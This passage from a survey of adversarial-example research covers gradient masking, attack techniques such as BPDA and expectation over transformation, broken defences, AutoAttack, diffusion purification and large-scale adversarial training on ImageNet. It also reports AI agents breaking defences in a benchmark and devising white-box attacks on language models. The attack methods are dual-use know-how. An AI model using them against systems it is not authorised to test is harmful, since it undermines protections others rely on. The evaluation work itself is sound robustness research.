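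This mistake is easier to make with ImageNet than with MNIST. For MNIST's handwritten digits, a tester can compare accuracy under attack with a proven lower limit. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) points out that the methods for proving such limits did not yet scale to ImageNet, so a failed attack was the only evidence of robustness there. Attacks on large photographs also take much more computing time, so designers are tempted to run too few steps.

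### How a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of it and how a tester can deal with each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. Pixels at 110 and 111 both become 96, so the measured slope is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. But if the attacker raises the pixel from 110 to 113, the classifier receives 128 instead of 96, so a change of three grey levels becomes a change of 32.

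The tester's answer is a differentiable stand-in, which Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence when it classifies the image, but swaps the awkward step for a smooth one when it computes the gradient. If the defence g is meant to return an image much like its input, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g does nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, measured at g(x)

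In the example, the classifier's own gradient might show that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The attack then moves the pixel from 110 to 111, 112 and 113, until it rounds to a higher value. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Random gradients come from defences that make random changes to the image or the network each time they run. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The answer is to average the gradient over many draws, r₁ to rₙ:

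∇ₓ (average of f) ≈ (1/n) × [∇ₓ f(x, r₁) + … + ∇ₓ f(x, rₙ)]

Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation (EOT). It looks for a perturbation that works on average, whatever the defence draws next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes from every round together. If each of 50 rounds halves the slope, about a quadrillionth of it is left, and if each round doubles it, the result is uselessly large. The tester can avoid the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z instead of x. This is called reparameterisation.

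Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

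Any of these signs suggests that the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

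### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. They studied the nine that claimed robustness to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

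| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered and random | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
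| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Some designers also combined their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the figure for the method alone.

Two of the nine defences were for ImageNet. One of them, input transformations, was a set of five ways to clean a photograph before classifying it: cropping and rescaling, storing colours with fewer bits, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and smoothly filling the gaps, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean photographs. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy in its designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues used averaging for the random steps, the "does nothing" stand-in for JPEG compression and colour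 reduction, and both techniques for the last two methods. At the smallest budget the designers had considered, accuracy fell to 0% and the attack produced its chosen wrong label on every image. Averaging let the attack work without knowing the random choices in advance, although the designers had credited their success partly to attackers lacking that knowledge.

The other ImageNet defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame, with more than 12,000 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of these combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed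 set. They drew new combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image in all ten runs.

Thermometer encoding is a defence whose designers overlooked a warning sign. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% against its designers' white-box attack. In the same tests, examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%. This was the warning sign, because a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without any encoding. The designers had also used their weak attack to make the training examples, so the network had learned to resist that attack rather than stronger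 ones.

Simple image cleaning is still being tried as a defence in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on screenshots of shopping pages that AI agents read. With JPEG compression, the agents' accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1% respectively. The successful attack combined a stand-in for JPEG with averaging over the noise, much as in 2018. The test covered only 60 pages.

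### Adversarial logit pairing

After these results, adversarial training was the obvious method to try on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a network on ImageNet with PGD examples, using 53 machines for about six days. They then added their own technique, logit pairing.

A logit is the score that a network gives a class before the scores become probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the right label to both an image and its perturbed copy. It does not tell the network that the two are nearly the same picture. Logit pairing adds a penalty for treating them differently:

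loss = adversarial training loss + λ × D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of logits for the clean image, f(x′) is the list for its adversarial copy, D measures how far apart the two lists are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that the penalty would make the network better at recognising what the two images have in common.

Adding logit pairing to adversarial training was reported to raise ImageNet accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. The best earlier defence had 1.5%. All three figures are for targeted attacks, which make a defence look stronger than untargeted attacks do.

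Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the network Kannan and colleagues had released. Under the same kind of targeted attack and the same budget, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attacker got the chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The stronger attack used no new technique. The original test had used at most 10 PGD steps of at most 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel by no more than 20/255 in total. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, from 16/255 below the original value to 16/255 above. A pixel that started near one edge could not reach the other, and the attack had little room to correct a step in the wrong direction. The released evaluation code used 20 steps by default. Engstrom and colleagues found that 100 steps were enough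 to lower accuracy substantially, and they ran their final attack for up to 1,000.

They also plotted the loss around individual images. Logit pairing had sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier near the original image, so gradient ascent took longer to find an adversarial example, but it still found one. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that if an attack succeeds equally often on two defences but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the defence that takes longer to break is no more robust.

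Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network, but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. Mosbach and colleagues added, in the method's favour, that the released network had learned from clean images only, while the method's designers mainly recommended using pairing with an equal mix of clean and adversarial images.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested many versions of the PGD attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They varied the step size and the number of steps, and restarted the attack from many random points. One Tiny ImageNet network from the defence's original designers had a robust accuracy of 31.8% under the default attack settings, but only 3.6% under stronger ones. However, when networks were trained on the recommended mixture of clean and adversarial images, pairing raised robust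 accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. When they were trained on adversarial images only, pairing raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. They could not tell whether these gains were real robustness or a remaining effect of the distorted loss surface.

Variants from the same paper that needed less computation did worse. One of these, logit squeezing, penalises large logits and uses no adversarial examples in training. It appeared to give 70.6% robust accuracy on MNIST, but an attack with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts reduced this to 5.0%. A single attack with default settings can therefore make a defence look more robust than it is, even on images of digits.

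### Adaptive attacks become standard, and defences still fail

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether the results had become trustworthy. They circumvented all thirteen of the defences they chose from leading conferences, each built on a different idea. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended model.

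Many designers had tested their defences with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had built attacks that were more complicated than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent and added complexity only when it failed. They attacked the whole defence where they could, and otherwise looked for the one or two components that provided most of the protection.

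Much of the work in the stronger tests went into choosing what the attack should maximise. Several defence papers had used a loss that could rise without bringing the image any closer to a wrong label, so even a perfect search would have failed. Attacks often worked when they instead took a real image of another class and perturbed the original until an inner layer of the network represented the two similarly. This method is especially useful against detectors, because the network's internal representation of the altered image then resembles that of a genuine one.

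Tramèr and colleagues concluded that better attacks needed only more careful use of existing tools. They added that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack

Automation can still catch the more common mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that testers could run a reasonable check without tuning anything. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

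- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and restarts from the best point so far. It uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- The second is the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine likely wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the most damaging one within a budget.
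- Square Attack changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

The different loss deals with a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose a network gives its top three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, which correspond to a probability of about 87% for the first. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no label, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Croce and Hein's loss uses a ratio instead. When the correct class has the highest score, it is

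loss = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. This gives −0.5 for both sets of scores, so the attack still has a slope to follow. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version left 79.67% and the ratio version left 41.16%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. For 48 of the models, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One of the worst cases was k-winners-take-all, a defence that also appears among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen. At each layer it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which its designers intended to spoil the gradients. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. FAB found no adversarial examples, and the two PGD-style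 attacks left 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%, a clear case of the warning sign in which a black-box attack outperforms gradient-based ones.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and do not claim that it finds the worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) add that it does not show how much further a better attack might reduce accuracy, and that it tests only one perturbation budget. They assembled attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, and these matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the budget also changed the ranking, and under the ℓ∞ norm all ten of the ImageNet models they compared moved by at least two places.

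### Diffusion purification

AutoAttack is also known to be weak against highly randomised defences, the most prominent of which is diffusion purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. The defence adds some noise to the incoming photograph and then uses the model to remove it. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation so that the model restores a clean picture, which then goes to an ordinary classifier. The defence must add enough noise to do this without destroying the content of the photograph.

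The best-known version is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Adversarial examples reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0%, but with DiffPure its accuracy on the same examples was 67.01%. Under Square Attack, accuracy was 62.88% with DiffPure and 9.25% without it. Because Square Attack did less damage than the full AutoAttack, the paper concluded that gradient masking did not explain the robustness. That comparison rules out only one warning sign of gradient masking, and only if the gradients in the full attack were accurate.

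DiffPure's original tests overstated its robustness. Computing the exact gradient requires keeping every denoising step in memory, which was often impossible, so DiffPure's designers used a numerical method that reconstructs the steps approximately. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the many denoising steps with a few larger ones that remove the same total amount of noise, and backpropagated through those. They used these gradients in PGD, averaging over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38% with the old gradients to 46.84% with the new ones. AutoAttack, the standard test, left 63.60% even with the better gradients, so it was weaker here than PGD with averaging. Another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

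The "does nothing" stand-in, which worked well for attacking JPEG, also made DiffPure look more secure than it was, leaving it with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains the difference by comparing how the defences change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, while a diffusion model makes larger structured changes, so a stand-in that assumes no change gives the wrong slope.

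Later tests confirm that the early figures were too high. *ADBM* (2024) computed full gradients on a sample of 512 images and found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.83%, down from the 71.29% originally reported. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) used a loss that disrupts the intermediate denoising steps. This attack lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion defences by over 20 points more than the best previous attacks did on CIFAR-10, and by over 10 points more on ImageNet at 4/255.

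Around 46% on CIFAR-10 is still a real improvement over an undefended network, and about the same as Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017. The source of this robustness is less clear. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker control of the random draws as well as the model, the defence did poorly. This suggests that the defence had mostly relied on randomness to avoid the attack's direction and had removed little of the perturbation.

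Defences do even worse when the threat model changes. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion defences on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes broad, smooth, natural-looking changes across the picture without keeping them within a standard norm limit. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. *TARO*'s own purifier held up substantially better, though new purifiers generally perform better in the papers that introduce them.

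The computation needed for a proper test is still a problem for photographs. *NADD* (2026), which introduces another diffusion purifier, follows a common protocol of 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 had substantially lowered the accuracy of adversarial logit pairing, so 20 steps are too few to show whether the ImageNet results for such defences are sound.

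### Ensemble everything everywhere

The same questions came up again in 2024 with a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. It gives a network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise and colour changes. It then takes predictions from several of the network's layers, on the theory that an attacker will struggle to fool all of them at once. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling each layer's scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

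The defence looked unusually promising. It took little compute to run, had about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did well under AutoAttack, all without adversarial training. People could also interpret its gradients. When the designers started from a blank image and changed it to raise the score for a class such as "cat", cat-like features appeared. Earlier robust networks had shown this too.

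In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence using the released code and attacked it at 8/255. CIFAR-100, in the last column, is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
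| Adding transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average, attacking that copy, and using the resulting images against the real defence. Those images should have failed if CrossMax had made the model truly robust. The test used only 100 images per dataset, but a fall of 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far outside the margin of error.

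An existing check would have revealed the problem earlier. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the one in the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious error. It ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original picture, so the total could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. For the new version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and how the defence classified the images.

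Their results apply to the released code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported somewhat higher figures, up to 72% on CIFAR-10, from larger models that they trained for longer and did not release. The robustness tests also used small photographs, so they don't directly measure robustness on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues still see value in using many resolutions, for example to make a network's decisions easier to inspect and to generate images.

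### AI agents as attackers

If breaking a defence is mostly careful work with known tools, an AI agent might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 75 defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed copies within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these copies is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

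The collection has 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises and 51 in their original, often untidy research code. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%). On the original code, it broke 9 of 51 (17%) according to one chart, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the original code, with 11 successes (21%), and worse on the exercises, with 13 (54%).

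The agents worked in four stages and failed on some defences at each one. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients through 22 of them, made a one-step attack work on 13, and made PGD work on 11. Old software caused many of the early failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. Where a defence masked its gradients, the agents could take attack steps but did not recognise that the gradients gave them a useless direction.

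These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents devised white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Image defences are a different target, but the result weakens the 2020 view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### Does a break refute the idea?

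A successful attack refutes the robustness figure reported for a particular model. Whether it also refutes the idea behind the model depends on what the attack shows. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated might still help in another form, though anyone who claims this needs to test it with a strong adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial training revived an approach that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

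The evidence against an idea is stronger when adding it makes a good defence worse. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less robust, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same with several other combinations. The evidence against adversarial logit pairing is weaker. The claim of 27.9% did not hold for the released network, but the idea may add a few points when combined with adversarial training, as its designers intended.

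Defense-GAN is unusual because its imperfect implementation resisted attack better than a perfect one would have. It replaces each input image of a digit with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, and a perfect version of the defence would pass these through unchanged, giving 0% accuracy. The actual program searches imperfectly for the closest image, so it altered many of them. A different attack succeeded only 45% of the time, so the table of nine defences lists Defense-GAN's accuracy as 55%.

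The designers of the ImageNet input transformations told Athalye and colleagues that rebuilding a picture from patches might be a stronger defence against an attacker who did not know exactly how the process worked. That may be true, but such an attacker is weaker than the one in the original paper.

Adversarial training has held up far better than the alternatives. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the results claimed for either of the two versions they tested. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 33.38% to 27.6% at 4/255. These drops were about three and six points, while other defences lost thirty or more. However, *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of testing methods, cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial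 training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Zhang and colleagues list only two other approaches that have lasted, both with guarantees: certified training, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

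## How far has adversarial training got on ImageNet?

Adversarial training lost far less accuracy than other defences when outside researchers attacked it, and it has produced the best ImageNet results under attack. The leading network classifies 71.0% of test photographs correctly when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. Networks with ordinary training get almost none right under the same attack. Much of the progress came from finding practical ways to train on a larger scale.

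### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a large network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two. One training step goes as follows.

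1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Hold θ fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each photograph, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed photographs, using their true labels.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, take the gradient of this loss with respect to θ, and move θ a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Throw the perturbations away and take the next batch.

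Suppose the network gives a clean photograph of a tabby cat a 90% probability of being a tabby cat. The loss is 0.11, so ordinary training would hardly change the parameters. If PGD finds a perturbation that cuts the probability to 20%, the loss is 1.61, and adversarial training has a large error to correct. Adversarial training needs fresh perturbations at every step, because the old ones may stop working once θ changes.

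Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although a different θ would have a different worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, under which the slope of a maximum equals the slope at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem applies only if the attack finds the true maximum, but PGD only approximates it. If the approximation is poor, the network may learn to resist only the weak attack, as the MNIST network trained on one-step examples did.

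### What each attack step costs

Every PGD step sends the photograph forward through the network to get the loss and backward to get the gradient. With k attack steps, the network therefore processes each photograph k + 1 times per update, compared with once in ordinary training. An attack step takes a little less computation than a training pass because it needs no gradient for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual ten-step training on CIFAR-10 takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

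An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the networks that recognise it are usually larger. Researchers on ImageNet have therefore tended to train with two or three attack steps and test the trained networks with far more.

### From one-step training to 59%

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016. They used one-step examples to save computation. Some of their networks then classified the perturbed photographs more accurately than the clean ones, and they named the cause label leaking. The one-step formula uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label, and a network can learn to read it. They avoided the problem by computing perturbations without the true label, but the trained networks still had little resistance to multi-step attacks.

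Cihang Xie and colleagues made the next large advance with feature denoising, a method published in 2019. They had noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in the photograph produces strong noise in the network's internal layers. They added blocks that smooth these layers by averaging each position with similar ones, and used 128 graphics processors to train the whole network against 30 steps of PGD. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% under 2,000 steps. These attacks were targeted, so the figures are not comparable with later ones for untargeted attacks.

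By 2023 most groups had settled on testing with AutoAttack, using untargeted attacks at 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the two best results of that year. Naman Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with a stack of small overlapping filters, and reached 59.4% robust accuracy and 78.2% clean accuracy. Chang Liu and colleagues trained Swin-L, a transformer that compares patches of the picture within small windows, and reached 59.6% robust accuracy and 78.9% clean accuracy.

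Small differences between robust accuracy figures mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives 62.3% for Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, based on a random sample of 1,000 test photographs. The 59.6% figure comes from RobustBench's selection of 5,000. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points, enough to cover the difference.

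### AdvXL

Wang and colleagues asked whether adversarial training would benefit from larger models and datasets, as language model training had. Earlier adversarially trained ImageNet networks had at most about 200 million parameters and learned mostly from ImageNet's own 1.28 million training photographs. The group's framework, AdvXL, raised both the parameter count and the number of training images to over a billion.

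No labelled collection is that large, so they used DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion pictures from the web with their captions. A caption is not one of 1,000 fixed labels, so the training needs a different loss. A text encoder from CLIP turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching picture. For one picture in a batch, the main part of the loss is

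loss = −log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)) ]

Here s is the similarity between the picture and its own caption, s₁ to sₙ are the picture's similarities to all the captions in the batch, and τ is an adjustable constant. The perturbation makes the picture less similar to its own caption and more similar to the others, and training counteracts this. The text encoder stays fixed.

Full-strength adversarial training on this many pictures would have taken about 250 times the computation of the previous best ImageNet network. Wang and colleagues reduced this to about 12 times by splitting the training into a long stage that used less computation per example and a short stage that used more. In the first stage, the largest network trained on 5.12 billion examples, attacked with only two steps and shrunk to 84×84 pixels, which is about a seventh of the pixels in a normal 224×224 input. In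 the second stage, it trained on 38.4 million examples at 224×224 pixels with three attack steps, followed by 6.4 million at 336×336.

Tests on a smaller network show why this works. Shrinking the first-stage pictures to 112×112 cut computation by three quarters, while robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of each picture saved as much computation but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%. Without the short second stage, the network trained on shrunken pictures reached only 39.3%.

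The number of attack steps mattered less than earlier results suggested. Robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one step or three. Even with one step in both stages, it was 50.6%, so the collapse that Kurakin's group saw did not recur. The small perturbation budget may be part of the reason, because a single step approximates the worst case better when the attacker can make only small changes.

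Wang and colleagues then trained larger networks on more data for longer. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size, and the computation figures are relative to the first row.

| Network | Training images | Computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
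| ViT-L | Adding ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | Same, trained for longer | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | Same, trained for longer | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | Adding LAION-400M (400 million) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | Adding DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H tripled the computation and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points with ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with the larger ImageNet-21K collection. A bigger network therefore seems to need more data to become more robust. More varied data also helped without extra training, as a comparison of the second and fourth rows shows. The best type of network changed with scale too. A convolutional network beat the transformer by 1.7 points with ImageNet alone but lost to it by 3.7 points with LAION-400M.

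The largest network, ViT-g, has just over a billion parameters. It reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter 11.4 points above Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. ViT-H, with the same extra training at 336×336, has the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy with about five eighths of the computation.

AdvXL was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but it also did well against other kinds. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 75, where the previous best figures for networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations were 56.2% and 33.8%. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets the attacker turn four pixel values from black to white, or spread much smaller changes over the whole picture. The ℓ1 budget allows 75 black-to-white changes. This is a better result than that of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which typically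 failed after changes to four pixels. But AdvXL still misclassifies more than half the photographs under the ℓ1 attack, so training against one norm only partly protects against another.

### What 71% leaves

The largest AdvXL network classifies about 84 out of 100 ImageNet photographs correctly when nobody attacks it, and 71 under attack. It would have got 16 of the 29 errors wrong anyway, so the attack causes the other 13. For Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, the attack caused about 19 errors per 100 photographs.

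Thirteen in 100 is a large improvement on an undefended network, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the photograph. The attack works on about 15% of the photographs that the network would otherwise get right. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with ten such photographs would have an 81% chance of making the network fail on at least one. Outcomes for photographs of the same object are probably not independent, so the true chance could be lower.

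AdvXL's 71.0% is an upper limit, like every robust accuracy figure, and it comes from the network's own designers. AdvXL was not on the RobustBench list of ImageNet networks that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed, where the highest robust accuracy was 62.12%. Outsiders may therefore have tried less hard to break AdvXL than the networks on the list.

There is some reason to expect AdvXL's figure to hold up. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, attacks beyond AutoAttack have lowered the figures of several networks that rely on adversarial training alone, but never by more than 0.13 points. The larger drops are for networks that add something to adversarial training, such as one with a layer based on differential equations, which fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. AdvXL has no such addition, though its size means a thorough attack takes a lot of computation.

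### Later results and larger budgets

No later result at 4/255 appears to have passed 71.0%. The closest successor is ΔCLIP, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained it adversarially on DataComp-1B from the start, with two attack steps at first and four at the end, but did not train it on ImageNet's labels. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the 1,000 classes, a method known as zero-shot classification. Its accuracy is 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255.

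That is lower than AdvXL's figure, but ΔCLIP has a harder task. The result suggests that its robustness does not depend on learning ImageNet's labels. The best earlier robust version of CLIP scored 42.5%, even though its designers had fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

In the same tests, ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack was lower on photographs from outside ImageNet. It was 49.4% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, it was 42.9%, compared with 63.3% without an attack. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that earlier networks got wrong, it was 21.6%. A robust accuracy of 60% or 71% on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to robustness on photographs from elsewhere.

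Much less is known about larger perturbation budgets. RobustBench ranks ImageNet networks only at 4/255, so there is no standard ImageNet figure at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The best-known ImageNet results at 16/255, from adversarial logit pairing and feature denoising, are for targeted attacks. When others tested the released adversarial logit pairing network, its accuracy was far lower than reported.

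Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used 8/255, but for a different task. They built AdvXL's image networks into LLaVA, an open model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. Under strong attacks, its captions scored on average 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, than those of models using earlier robust versions of CLIP. Its accuracy on questions rose by 11.7%. These results show that AdvXL's networks remain useful outside ImageNet classification, but caption scores can't be converted into ImageNet accuracy.

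### The CIFAR records

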